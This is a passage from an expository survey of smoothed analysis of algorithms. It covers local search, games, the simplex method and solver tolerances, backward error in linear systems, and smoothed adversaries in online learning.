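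But the proof for 2-opt doesn't carry over directly. When a vertex moves, each of its edges adds to the cut or subtracts from it, depending on which group the neighbour is in. A vertex with 30 neighbours has 2^30 possible patterns of pluses and minuses, and the second step of the proof would have to add up the probabilities for all of them. Later proofs therefore use two successive moves of the same vertex. The edges to neighbours that didn't move in between cancel out, which leaves far fewer patterns. Xi Chen and colleagues used this approach in 2020 to prove a bound for general graphs, but it still grows slightly faster than any polynomial.

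### Games on graphs

Linear programs had a polynomial-time algorithm long before smoothed analysis, but none is known for certain two-player games. For these games, smoothed analysis therefore does more than explain why an existing method is fast.

In these games, two players, Max and Min, move a token along the arrows of a graph. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow from there. Each arrow has a reward, which Max tries to make large and Min tries to make small. In a discounted game, a reward after t moves is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is below 1. In a mean-payoff game, only the long-run average reward counts. Researchers use such games to design controllers that must work in any environment.

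Policy iteration starts with a policy for Min, which is a choice of one arrow at each of Min's positions. It works out Max's best reply, switches every choice that Min could improve, and repeats. With n positions and m arrows, it needs at most 6m/(1 − γ) × ln(n/(1 − γ)) rounds. This bound is good for γ = 0.9 but exponential in n if γ is as close to 1 as 1 − 2^-n.

In every game, the best policies are the same for all γ above some threshold, even γ extremely close to 1. Without noise, this threshold can be exponentially close to 1, because two choices may be almost equally good. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) shows that random noise on the rewards makes such near-ties rare. With this noise, the threshold exceeds 1 − 1/x with probability at most m²n²φ/x, up to constant and logarithmic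 factors.

Their algorithm solves the game for γ = 0, 0.63, 0.86, 0.95 and so on, dividing 1 − γ by e each time, and checks whether the resulting policies are optimal in the real game. If about n ln n attempts all fail, it switches to a method that needs at most n^n rounds. The calculation is then similar to the one for 2-opt. The probability that a run takes more than x rounds falls roughly like 1/x, and the logarithm of the n^n limit is only n ln n, so the expected number of rounds is polynomial.

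Researchers claimed a result of this kind for mean-payoff games in 2011 but retracted it. In 2024 Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra proved one for ergodic graphs, in which all positions have the same value. *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (Loff and Skomra, October 2026) removed this restriction independently of Asadi and colleagues. Its bounds hold with high probability rather than in expectation, but they also cover value iteration, which repeatedly updates estimates of each position's value. This paper and the one by Asadi and colleagues both analyse specially designed variants, so they don't yet explain why the standard form of policy iteration is fast.

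### Gradient descent and random edges

Two papers from November 2026 extend smoothed analysis to settings where it is less clear what the noise represents.

Gradient descent minimises a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. If the function is convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with flat parts) and its curvature is at most L, getting within ε of the minimum can take on the order of 1/ε steps, because the bowl may be almost flat near the bottom. In *From Worst-Case to Smoothed Complexity in Continuous Optimization*, Cortild and Cartis (2026) add a random quadratic function of size s², which curves upwards in every direction. The expected number of steps is then at most of order (1 + L/s²) log(1/ε).

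This guarantee is for the perturbed function, whose minimum is in a different place. If the original minimum is at distance 1 from the centre of the added bowl, the shift can add s²/2 to the error on average. To keep this below ε, s² must be at most 2ε, and the bound then becomes about (L/2ε) log(1/ε), which is no better than the classical one. So adding noise does not give a faster way to minimise the original function. The noise also differs from ordinary measurement error, which could as easily reduce the curvature as increase it. The result fits practice best where the objective already includes a term like the added bowl.

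*Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (Dey, Dufoulon and colleagues, 2026) studies a network of n computers that exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds. The computers must agree on a maximal independent set, in which no two members are neighbours and every computer outside the set has a neighbour in it. A method from the 1980s takes on the order of log n rounds, and in October 2026 Khoury and Schild proved that some networks require at least log n / log log n.

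The noise flips each possible link with probability p, creating it if absent and removing it if present. When p is a large enough constant times (ln n)/n, an algorithm finishes in order √(log n) rounds with high probability, whatever the original network. When p is below (1/2 − δ)(ln n)/n for some constant δ > 0, noise gives no advantage on some networks. The change is therefore abrupt, and helpful noise is large relative to a sparse network. With a million computers, ln n is about 14, so a network in which each has four neighbours would gain more random links than it had real ones. The speed-up also matters mainly in theory, since for a billion computers √(log₂ n) is about 5.5 and log₂ n / log₂ log₂ n is about 6.1.

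Dey and colleagues compare this with graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same except for the names of their vertices. If noise flips links in one of the graphs with probability of order 1/n, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, which no known algorithm achieves in the worst case. With much less noise, most vertices keep exactly the same links, and the problem is essentially as hard as before.

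### Which optimization problems noise makes easy

In 2004 Beier and Vöcking proved a theorem that settles this question for binary optimization problems, a large class in which the goal is to find the best list of n yes-or-no decisions. Each "yes" contributes a certain amount to the objective, and only some lists are allowed. Examples include knapsack and the travelling salesman problem, which has one decision for each edge.

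The Beier–Vöcking theorem states that such a problem has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when a randomised algorithm can solve it in pseudo-polynomial time. This means that the running time may grow polynomially with the size of the numbers in the input, and not merely with how many digits they have. (The theorem uses a guarantee with high probability rather than in expectation.)

To see why a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is enough, suppose each contribution has density at most φ and the best list beats the runner-up by at most ε. The two lists differ in some decision i. The value of the best list with "no" for i doesn't depend on contribution i, and the value of the best list with "yes" is contribution i plus something that doesn't depend on it. These two values are within ε of each other only if contribution i lies in an interval of width 2ε, which has probability at most 2φε. Summing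 over all n decisions, the probability of a gap this small is at most 2nφε.

With n = 100 and φ = 100, the best list therefore wins by more than 5 × 10^-7 at least 99% of the time. Rounding every contribution to eight decimal places changes the difference between two lists by at most 100 × 5 × 10^-9 = 5 × 10^-7, so the winner stays the same in those cases. In general, a number of digits proportional to log(nφ) is enough. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm, such as the one for knapsack, handles such short numbers in polynomial time.

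Noise almost certainly does not make the travelling salesman problem solvable in polynomial time, because the problem is NP-hard even when there are only two possible edge lengths. Suppose every edge has length 0.25 or 0.75, so two tours of different length differ by at least 0.5. Noise that lengthens each edge by a uniformly random amount between 0 and 1/(4n) adds at most 0.25 to any tour, so the shortest tour after the noise was also a shortest tour before it. The probability density of this noise is at most φ = 4n, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n and φ would solve the original NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

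Noise doesn't help here because every nearby instance it can produce is at least as hard as the original. Similarly, the adversary in the unit-interval example could choose a point in the middle of a wide bad stretch. The result for 2-opt still holds because 2-opt only has to reach a tour that no single exchange improves, not necessarily the shortest tour.

### Hardness that survives noise

A similar argument applies to two-player games in which each player chooses one of n options and a table lists the payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, each player picks options with certain probabilities, and neither can gain by changing their own probabilities. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an equilibrium by moving from vertex to vertex, much like the simplex method, and it too can take exponentially many steps. Spielman and Teng conjectured that noise would make the problem easy.

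In 2006 Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Teng showed that a fast algorithm for finding equilibria in noisy games is very unlikely to exist. If noise changes every payoff by at most δ, it changes the expected payoff from any strategy by at most δ. A player in an equilibrium of the noisy game can therefore gain at most 2δ by deviating in the original game. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that when δ is polynomially small, finding such a near-equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact one. A fast algorithm for noisy games would therefore also solve the original problem.

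This left open whether stronger noise might help. In 2020 Shant Boodaghians and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard even when the noise is a fixed fraction of the payoff range. They needed a different proof, because much faster algorithms exist for finding near-equilibria with a fixed error.

Sometimes noise doesn't make a particular algorithm fast, even though the problem is easy. A Markov decision process has a single player, whose moves can lead to a random next position. Linear programming solves such processes in polynomial time. Policy iteration is another popular method, but in 2023 Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis constructed processes on which its standard form takes at least 2^(n^c) rounds, for some constant c > 0, even after noise is added to both rewards and probabilities. Noise again doesn't help because policy iteration is slow on every process within a polynomially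 small distance of theirs.

A likely reason why chance moves make such a difference is that probabilities multiply. Fifty heads in a row from fair coins have a probability of about 10^-15, and a slight bias in each coin leaves the event about as rare. An adversary can use such events to create tiny differences between policies without relying on any exact number. Asadi and colleagues conclude that their result for games cannot extend to games with chance moves. The lower bound rules this out only for policy iteration, so another algorithm might still work.

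Noise can also remove one source of difficulty and leave another. In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) let an adversary choose all the parameters of a network of ReLU units, then add Gaussian noise to them. Each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A learner sees random inputs with the network's outputs and has to find a function that predicts those outputs accurately.

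For two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, earlier work found a polynomial-time learner that works as long as the weight matrix is not nearly degenerate, as it would be with two almost identical rows. Noise makes such matrices unlikely, so the learner succeeds with high probability. For three layers, Daniely and colleagues prove that no efficient learner exists even with noisy parameters. Their proof assumes that certain simple functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. The difficulty of learning three-layer networks therefore does not come from degenerate weights.

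Networks with two layers are also hard to learn if the inputs are strings of random 0s and 1s with a little Gaussian noise added, even when the parameters are noisy too. In both results, an adversary designs the network and chooses the noise level, so the results leave open whether a larger, fixed amount of noise would make such networks learnable.

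## Does smoothed analysis really explain performance in practice?

The smoothed bounds for the simplex method apply to linear programs with random noise in every coefficient. Whether they explain the method's speed on programs from industry depends on what that noise represents. There are three common interpretations:

- The noise shows that slow inputs are isolated. It need not exist in reality, because it is enough that almost every input close to a slow one is fast.
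- The noise represents errors that real data already contain, from measurement or rounding.
- The algorithm adds the noise itself and solves a problem close to the one it received.

Spielman and Teng relied on two interpretations, isolation and errors in the data. Bach and colleagues call smoothed analysis a breakthrough that led to sound theorems, but they doubt that either interpretation fits real linear programs. They also criticize it as a scientific theory because s can stand for so many different things.

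### Sparse programs

In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero, so a typical constraint in a program with 10,000 variables involves only about ten of them. Gaussian noise makes the other 9,990 coefficients non-zero too. In a model of a country's bakeries, one bakery's flour limit would then depend slightly on every product of every other bakery.

Programs with any zeros have probability zero in this model, so they cannot affect the average. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out that the simplex method is slow on every sparse program. But if a slow program has no ties, the method takes the same route on every program close enough to it, and the smoothed bound limits how large this slow neighbourhood can be. Real programs often do have ties. For example, more than d constraints may meet at one vertex, and a simplex method can then spend many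 steps without leaving it. Spielman and Teng acknowledged that their model excludes such programs.

They also suggested two kinds of noise that keep zeros in place. Zero-preserving noise changes only the non-zero entries. Relative noise replaces each number x with x(1 + sg), where g is a Gaussian random number, so large numbers change more than small ones. They left open whether the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity with relative noise.

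Smoothed analysis does not explain good performance for at least one pivot rule, Bland's rule, which always picks the lowest-numbered variable that improves the objective. Bach and colleagues apply it to a version of the Klee–Minty example, which for two variables is to maximise x₂ subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and εx₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − εx₁. From (0, 0), raising either variable would improve the objective, but Bland's rule picks x₁, and the method then visits all four vertices. Suppose ε is 1/4 and noise turns its two occurrences into 0.24 and 0.27. The objective values along the route change from 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to 0, 0.24, 0.73 and 1. They still rise at every step, so the route stays the same. The same holds with more variables, as long as every occurrence of ε remains between 0 and 1/2, so the route is still exponentially long even if the noise does not shrink as the program grows.

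The zeros matter because they let x₁ affect the last variable only through a chain of all the variables in between. With 50 variables and ε = 1/4, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes x₅₀ by about 3 × 10^-30. Noise in the non-zero entries changes each link of the chain by a few percent but never reverses its direction. Noise in the zero entries would let x₁ affect x₅₀ directly, by about s, which is far more than its effect through the chain. The Markov decision processes on which policy iteration stays slow despite noise probably work similarly, with multiplied probabilities in place of the chain.

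The example is weaker evidence against the simplex method in general. All the smoothed bounds are for the shadow vertex rule, and nobody has shown that Bland's rule is fast, even with noise that fills in the zeros. The shadow vertex rule might still be fast with noise that preserves the zeros. But there is no such theorem, so the claim that slow inputs are isolated remains unproved for sparse programs.

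### Precision

Solver manuals advise users to supply the most precise data they can. They recommend whole numbers where available, and otherwise double precision (about 16 digits) over single precision (about 7). But if small errors in the data made linear programs easier, rougher data should help. The best smoothed bound on the number of pivot steps falls by a factor of 10 when the noise is 100 times larger.

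One reason is that rounding can turn exactly dependent constraints into nearly dependent ones. For instance, the coefficient rows (1, 1/3) and (3, 1) are multiples of each other, so they do not determine a vertex, and the simplex method never uses them as a pair. Rounding 1/3 to 0.3333 makes the rows determine a vertex, but finding it means solving a linear system with a condition number of about 110,000. The condition number of a matrix A is ‖A‖ × ‖A⁻¹‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. When the condition number is 10^k, the solution can lose up to k digits of accuracy.

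This seems to contradict one of the main results of smoothed analysis, that noise makes large condition numbers unlikely. Spielman and Teng give a short proof in their survey. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the entries of an arbitrary d × d matrix to get a matrix A.

1. If ‖A⁻¹‖ is at least K, then A shrinks some vector of length 1 to a length of at most 1/K. At least one entry of this vector has size 1/√d or more. Dividing by that entry shows that the matching column of A is within √d/K of the span of the other columns.
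2. Fix the other columns. The noise moves the remaining column towards or away from their span by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation s. The probability that it ends up within √d/K of the span is at most √d/(Ks).
3. There are d columns, so the probability that ‖A⁻¹‖ is at least K is at most d^1.5/(Ks).

For a 100 × 100 matrix and s = 0.001, ‖A⁻¹‖ exceeds 10^9 with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The running time of many numerical algorithms depends on the condition number of the input, so a bound like this immediately gives those algorithms a smoothed guarantee.

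The theorem and the advice are compatible. A matrix with exactly dependent rows has an infinite condition number, and noise makes it finite, which is an improvement by the theorem's measure. But the simplex method could ignore the dependent rows before the noise was added, and afterwards it may have to work with a badly conditioned matrix. The smoothed bounds also count steps in exact arithmetic, so they don't include the effects of numerical errors.

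Rounding errors are too small to explain the observed speed. Double-precision numbers have a relative precision of about 10^-16. If the perturbation size s is 10^-16, the best smoothed bound for a program with 100 variables and 1,000 constraints is about 9 × 10^14 pivot steps, ignoring constant factors. That many steps would take about 30 years at a million steps per second.

### Independence

Measurement errors can be much larger than rounding errors, but the smoothed model also assumes that errors in different coefficients are independent. Bach and colleagues question this assumption with an example from robust optimization, the study of decisions that remain acceptable when the data change. In PILOT4, a standard test problem, one constraint requires a weighted sum of variables to be at least 23.387405. Its coefficients include −15.79081, −8.598819 and 717.562256, which look like measurements.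 But if each of these coefficients changes independently by as little as 0.1%, the original solution falls short of the required minimum by about 35 on average, or 150% of that minimum.

Such small changes can have this effect only if some terms in the sum are in the tens of thousands and almost cancel. If the coefficients contained independent errors of 0.1%, the solution would be useless. Bach and colleagues conclude that the coefficients are either much more accurate than that or related to each other in ways that independent noise destroys.

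The example concerns the solution, not the time needed to find it, and a program with an unstable solution can still be easy to solve, both before and after the noise. The example is also compatible with much smaller errors. With independent changes of one part in ten million, the average shortfall would be only about 0.015%. But the smoothed bound is far higher for such a small s, so anyone who attributes the noise to measurement has to say how large the errors are, and their size will differ from one program to the next.

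### By-the-book analysis

Bach and colleagues propose starting from the software instead. In a by-the-book analysis, researchers first study how good implementations work and what their inputs look like, then turn these observations into a mathematical model, and only then try to prove a bound. Otherwise, they might prove a bound in terms of some convenient quantity and look afterwards for reasons why it should be small.

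For the simplex method, they read the source code of two solvers and the manuals of two others, and interviewed developers. All four solvers have a feasibility tolerance, which is the amount by which a solution may violate a constraint and still count as valid. They need one because computers round numbers during the calculation. All four can also make small random changes to the program:

| Solver | Default tolerance | Random changes |
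|---|---|---|
| Glop | 10^-6 | to the objective, in the dual method; off by default |
| Gurobi | 10^-6 | in all its simplex codes, in proportion to the tolerance |
| HiGHS | 10^-7 | to the objective at the start of the dual method; to violated bounds in the primal method |
| MOSEK | 10^-6 | in all its simplex codes, in proportion to the tolerance |

The primal method is the one described so far. The dual method applies the same idea to the dual program, in which the objective and the limits swap roles, so changing the dual program's objective corresponds to changing the original program's limits. Developers make these changes mainly to stop the method from stalling at vertices where too many constraints meet. They have also found that larger changes tend to work better, but there was no theory to explain why.

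In the model of Bach and colleagues, the solver raises each limit by a random amount between 0 and the tolerance, usually close to half the tolerance. It does not change the coefficients, so a sparse program stays sparse. It then follows the shadow vertex rule with a random auxiliary objective, as in Bach and Huiberts's method. The adversary can choose the whole program, and all the randomness comes from the solver.

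Noise in the limits is enough for a proof like the earlier ones, because it still leaves most vertices on the route with some slack on the other constraints. The expected number of steps is at most of order

d^1.5 ln n × √( (M/τ) × ln(dκN ln n / (τδ)) )

Here τ is the feasibility tolerance and δ is a similar tolerance for the objective. κ is the largest condition number that can occur, and N is a bound on the size of the objective. Both κ and N appear only inside a logarithm, so even very large values have little effect.

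M is the mean width of the feasible region, which is its width averaged over all directions. The width in one direction is the distance between two parallel walls that face that direction and touch the region from either side. For a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the mean width is about 8.

The bound is useful only if M is moderate, so Bach and colleagues estimated it for two collections of test programs, using 100 random directions for each program. In the more recent collection, MIPLIB 2017, 111 programs had a mean width below 100 and only 12 had one above 10,000. In the older NETLIB collection, 14 programs were below 100 and 18 above 10,000. Bach and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen units cause the very wide regions, a problem solvers usually correct before they start. The measurements leave out many programs that the solver reported as unbounded or infeasible, including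 56 of the 114 in NETLIB. If a region really is unbounded, its mean width is infinite and the theorem gives no information.

This analysis avoids all three objections because it leaves the coefficients' zeros, precision and relations to one another unchanged. It also removes the apparent conflict over precision, because in practice random changes to the limits help solvers, while imprecise coefficients harm them.

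The numerical bounds are still no better than before. Bach and colleagues suggest M = 1,000, N = 10^9 and tolerances of 10^-6 as plausible values. With these values, their explicit bound for 100 variables and 1,000 constraints is about 10^12 steps for the final phase alone, whereas the observed number is usually in the thousands at most. The bound also grows like d^1.5, while the observed growth is close to linear. It implies that a tolerance 100 times smaller could make the method 10 times slower, but they know of no report of an effect that large. They attribute this to their proof, which measures progress only by the noise and ignores the shape of the region.

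The model also differs from the software in several ways:

- It uses exact arithmetic and the shadow vertex rule. Most solvers use the steepest-edge rule, which picks the edge along which the objective rises fastest per unit of distance, and there are few tools for analysing it.
- It changes the limits once, at the start. Solvers may add and remove changes throughout the run.
- Its random amounts follow an exponential distribution, but the solvers whose code is public draw theirs uniformly from an interval.

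Bach and colleagues also admit that they departed slightly from their own method. They had planned to use the region's diameter but switched to its mean width after starting the proof, because the mean width gave a better bound and was easier to measure. Nobody has yet tested whether programs with a large mean width take longer to solve.

Some evidence suggests that the proof captures a real effect. The proof predicts that the boundary of a shadow should curve more where its vertices are crowded together, if the plane has a random direction. In 1998 Stefan Fischer drew two shadows of the NETLIB program scagr25. The shadow on a partly random plane shows this pattern, and the one on a fixed plane doesn't. That is only one program, but smoothed analysis with noise in the coefficients has no comparable test on real data.

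### Noise added on purpose

The noise in these solvers is real because the solver adds it, and it is acceptable because users tolerate small violations. Numerical analysts have a general name for this kind of accuracy. An answer has small backward error if it is the exact solution to a slightly different problem. For a linear system Ax = b, the backward error of an answer y is the smallest ε for which some matrix D satisfies

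(A + D)y = b, with ‖D‖ ≤ ε‖A‖

This equals ‖Ay − b‖ / (‖A‖ × ‖y‖), so one can compute it without knowing the true solution. The forward error is the distance between y and the true solution, divided by the length of the true solution.

Forward and backward error can be very different. The equations x₁ = 1 and 0.000001 x₂ = 0.000001 have the solution (1, 1), so the answer (1, 0) has a forward error of 71%. But (1, 0) solves the system exactly if the second equation becomes 0.000001 x₁ + 0.000001 x₂ = 0.000001, so its backward error is at most one in a million. If the coefficients are uncertain by that much, there is no way to tell which answer is right, but if they are exact, (1, 0) is wrong. In PILOT4, even a change of 0.1% can be too much.

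Where a small backward error is good enough, an algorithm can add noise to its input and solve the noisy problem. This approach has recently led to faster algorithms for diagonalising matrices and for solving sparse linear systems. In *From smoothed analysis to backward error*, Dereziński, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) asked whether random noise is the best way to choose the nearby problem. In smoothed analysis, only the scale of the noise can depend on the input, whereas backward error allows any small change, including one that the algorithm tailors to the input.

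They compare algorithms that can use an n × n matrix A only by multiplying A or its transpose (A with its rows and columns swapped) by vectors the algorithm chooses. Many methods for very large systems work this way. With n products, an algorithm can read the whole matrix column by column and then solve the system directly, so a method is interesting only if it needs far fewer products.

In April 2026, Dereziński, Nakatsukasa and Rebrova presented a method with this property in *Towards Universal Convergence of Backward Error in Linear System Solvers*. They first studied positive semidefinite systems, in which A is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. They proved that Richardson iteration, a method from 1911, reaches a backward error of at most 1/k after k steps, whatever the condition number. Each step subtracts (Ay − b)/‖A‖ from the current answer y. In the example above, one step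 from (0, 0) gives a backward error of about one in a million, although x₂ takes about 700,000 steps to get halfway to its true value. The method makes slow progress only in directions that A shrinks almost to nothing, and errors in those directions hardly affect the backward error.

Richardson iteration works less well for general systems, and the April paper uses a different method. It repeatedly multiplies vectors by A and its transpose, then picks the combination of the resulting vectors with the smallest backward error. This takes on the order of log(κ)/ε products, where κ is the condition number of A. To remove the dependence on κ, the algorithm first adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to A, which makes an extremely large condition number unlikely. About log(n)/ε products are then enough. For a million equations and ε = 0.01, that is roughly 1,400 products instead of a million, ignoring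 constant factors.

The November paper proves that the usual approach of smoothed analysis cannot achieve anything similar. Suppose an algorithm adds noise from any distribution chosen without looking at A, and then solves the noisy system with a forward error of at most 5%. It still needs on the order of n products in the worst case, even if it knows exactly what the noise was. The proof has three main steps:

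1. Let A itself be a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. Its condition number is typically around n, which is already too large for standard methods to finish quickly. Adding noise that is independent of A, and at most about a sixth of its size, does not reliably make the condition number smaller.
2. After t products with A and t with its transpose, part of the matrix is still hidden. In suitable coordinates, a block with n − t rows and n − t columns is still completely random, whatever the algorithm has seen so far.
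3. This hidden block is itself likely to be badly conditioned, and it strongly affects the solution. An algorithm that has used far fewer than n products therefore cannot know the solution accurately.

Noise rules out extremely large condition numbers but leaves ones of about n, which are large enough to cause trouble when n is a million. The fast algorithm also starts with noise that doesn't depend on the input, but it doesn't try to solve the resulting system accurately. It looks for an answer with small backward error, which means the answer exactly solves a system close to the original. That nearby system depends on A and b. For linear systems, smoothed analysis therefore greatly overestimates the work needed to solve a nearby problem.

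A change tailored to the input must also be random. Dereziński and colleagues show that every deterministic algorithm needs on the order of n products for some systems, even to reach a backward error of 1/2. In the proof, an adversary chooses the matrix while the algorithm is running, so that each product reveals as little as possible. A random first step prevents this because the adversary cannot predict it.

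Symmetric matrices are an exception. For these, a deterministic algorithm needs at most 5/ε products, or 500 for ε = 0.01, however many equations there are. No algorithm, even a randomized one, can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

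## What can be learned when the adversary chooses distributions instead of inputs?

The simplex method and 2-opt each receive a single input, and noise in that input keeps their running time low. A learning system receives inputs one after another, and whoever supplies them may choose each one based on the system's earlier answers. We measure its performance by the number of mistakes it makes.

Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari brought smoothed adversaries into this setting in 2011. In the version that has since become standard, used by Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, the adversary no longer picks an input for noise to shift. They pick a probability distribution, and chance draws the input from it. Their freedom is measured against a base distribution, such as the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. A distribution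 P is σ-smooth if, for every event A,

P(A) ≤ (probability of A under the base distribution) / σ

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1, not a noise level. When σ = 1, the adversary must use the base distribution, so the inputs are independent draws from it. When σ = 0.01, it can put all the probability on any set that has probability 1% under the base distribution. As σ approaches 0, the restriction on the adversary disappears. When each input is a single number in [0, 1] and the base distribution is uniform, this is the density-bound model with φ = 1/σ.

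A σ-smooth adversary picks such a distribution in every round. An adaptive adversary picks it after seeing all earlier inputs and the learner's answers.

### Why thresholds cannot be learned in the worst case

Online learning lasts for T rounds. In each round the learner receives an input, predicts its label (+ or −) and then sees the correct label. The adversary also chooses the labels, and smoothness does not restrict them. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number made by the fixed rule in a given class that makes the fewest. Learning succeeds if the regret grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per round tends to zero.

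Thresholds on [0, 1] are one of the simplest classes. The rule with threshold θ labels an input + if it is at least θ and − otherwise. Suppose some threshold generates the labels and the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. After n examples, the only inputs whose labels are in doubt lie between the largest example labelled − and the smallest labelled +. A new input falls into this gap only if it is closer to θ than every earlier input on the same side. At most two of the n + 1 inputs can be the closest on their side, one on each, so the new input falls into the gap with probability at most 2/(n + 1).

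A worst-case adversary can prevent learning by repeatedly bisecting the interval that could still contain the threshold θ. The first input is 1/2. If the learner predicts +, the adversary labels it −, so θ must be larger than 1/2, and the next input is 3/4. The learner is wrong in every round, although some threshold always fits all the labels. Random guessing only halves the number of mistakes on average.

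After 20 rounds the interval of doubt is about 10^-6 wide, and the adversary has to hit its middle. A σ-smooth adversary cannot do this reliably, because its probability of hitting an interval of width w is at most w/σ. For σ = 0.01 and w = 10^-6, this bound is 10^-4. Even if the adversary tried in each of 1,000 rounds, it would succeed at most 0.1 times on average.

Two measures of a class's complexity describe this difference:

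- The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can give a single input either label, but it cannot label one input + and a larger one −. Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1.
- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds in which an adversary can force a mistake every time and still leave some rule in the class that fits all the labels. For thresholds on n possible inputs it is about log₂ n, and on the whole interval it is infinite.

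With independent inputs, the best possible regret is of order √(dT), where d is the VC dimension. Against an unrestricted adversary, the Littlestone dimension replaces d. Most natural classes have infinite Littlestone dimension, so they have no worst-case guarantee. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that against a σ-smooth adversary, even an adaptive one, finite VC dimension is enough for a regret guarantee.

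### The coupling argument

The learner first replaces the infinite class with a finite cover. For every rule in the class, the cover must contain a rule that disagrees with it only on a region of probability at most ε under the base distribution. For thresholds and a uniform base distribution, evenly spaced thresholds form such a cover. In general, (41/ε)^d rules are enough.

The learner then runs Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives each rule in the cover a weight, lowers the weight whenever the rule makes a mistake, and predicts using a rule picked at random with probability proportional to its weight. If the cover has N rules, the regret against the best of them is of order √(T ln N).

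The best rule in the full class could still do much better than its stand-in. Any fixed rule disagrees with its stand-in in at most Tε/σ rounds on average. But the best rule isn't known in advance, so the number of disagreements has to be small for all of the infinitely many rules at once. Classical VC theory guarantees this if the inputs are independent. The classical proof fails when an adaptive adversary makes each input depend on the previous ones.

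Haghtalab and colleagues solved this problem with a coupling, which means generating two random processes together so that each has the right distribution and the two are closely related. Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, found a shorter construction. In each round:

1. Draw k points independently from the base distribution, whatever the adversary has chosen.
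2. Let r(z) be the adversary's probability density at a point z divided by the base density there. Keep each point z with probability σ × r(z). This is never more than 1, because r(z) is at most 1/σ.
3. If any points are left, pick one of them at random as the input for this round. Otherwise, draw the input directly from the adversary's distribution.

Step 2 keeps each point with probability proportional to r, so the input has exactly the distribution the adversary chose. The average of r over the base distribution is 1, so each point survives with probability σ, and all k points are discarded with probability (1 − σ)^k.

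Suppose the base is uniform on [0, 1], σ = 0.01, and the adversary chooses the uniform distribution on the interval from 0.30 to 0.31. Then r is 100 inside the interval and 0 outside, so step 2 keeps exactly the points inside. On average, 14 of 1,400 draws land there. The probability that none does is 0.99^1400, or about 8 × 10^-7, so the probability of at least one such failure in 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.0008. No coupling can do better in this example, because the way the draws are matched with the adversary's input doesn't change the probability that all 1,400 independent draws miss the interval.

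Except with this small probability, all 1,000 of the adversary's inputs are among 1.4 million independent draws from the base distribution. The adversary's knowledge of the past affects only which of the draws become inputs.

This is enough to complete the proof, because adding points to a set never reduces the number in a given region. So if no region of disagreement contains many of the 1.4 million draws, none contains many of the inputs. The draws are independent, so VC theory applies to them. With ε = 10^-6, a region of disagreement contains at most 1.4 draws on average, and even the fullest one contains only on the order of d ln(1/ε).

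With a suitable ε, the expected regret is at most of order

√(Td ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ))

apart from even smaller logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, d = 10 and σ = 0.01, the first term is about 12,700, or 1.3% of the rounds, without constant factors. If σ falls to 10^-6, the adversary can concentrate their inputs 10,000 times more, but this term rises only to about 15,900.

Some dependence on σ is unavoidable. An adversary with σ = 0.01 can divide [0, 1] into 100 blocks and always choose the uniform distribution on one of them. It can then treat the blocks as 100 inputs and repeatedly halve the set of blocks, about six times. Haghtalab and colleagues extended this idea to larger classes and showed that the regret can reach order √(dT log(1/(σd))).

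The logarithm matters most when inputs have many coordinates. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 in each of 100 coordinates has a peak density of about 40^100. Relative to the uniform distribution on a region of volume 1, σ is about 10^-160, but ln(1/σ) is only about 369. Linear classifiers with 100 coordinates have VC dimension 101, so the bound becomes informative after roughly 100,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

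The coupling also works for other problems in which extra points can only make a failure more likely. In one, vectors of length at most 1 arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must give each a plus or minus sign to keep every coordinate of the running total small. In n dimensions, an unrestricted adversary can make some coordinate grow like √(T/n). Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to order log²(Tn/σ), but only if each of the adversary's distributions varies equally in every direction. Without this condition, an adversary with σ = 1/(20n²T²) can still force growth of order √(T/n), probably because it can keep choosing vectors almost at right angles to the current total, which then gets longer whichever sign the algorithm picks.

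### The price of efficient computation

Nobody could run Hedge on a cover of this size, because it keeps a weight for each rule and the formula allows about 10^76 rules for d = 10 and ε = 10^-6. In practice, people train a model by empirical risk minimisation, which means searching for the rule with the fewest errors on the data so far. Theorists often treat this search as an oracle, a subroutine that returns the best rule in one step. They call a learner oracle-efficient if it needs only a moderate number of oracle calls and little other computation.

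A learner can fail if it simply calls the oracle in every round and uses the rule it returns. Suppose there is only one possible input and the class contains two rules, "always +" and "always −". The adversary knows which rule has fewer errors so far, and therefore which one the oracle will return, so it declares the opposite label. The learner is wrong every time, while the better of the two rules is wrong at most half the time. Smoothness doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only the inputs and the problem comes from the labels.

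A standard remedy is to add random noise to each rule's record before choosing the best rule, so that the adversary can't predict the choice. This resembles the random auxiliary objective that Bach and Huiberts added to the simplex method. Block and colleagues generate the noise by drawing points from the base distribution, giving each a random Gaussian weight, and passing them to the oracle with the real data. Their learner calls the oracle once per round and has regret of order √(dT ln T / σ).

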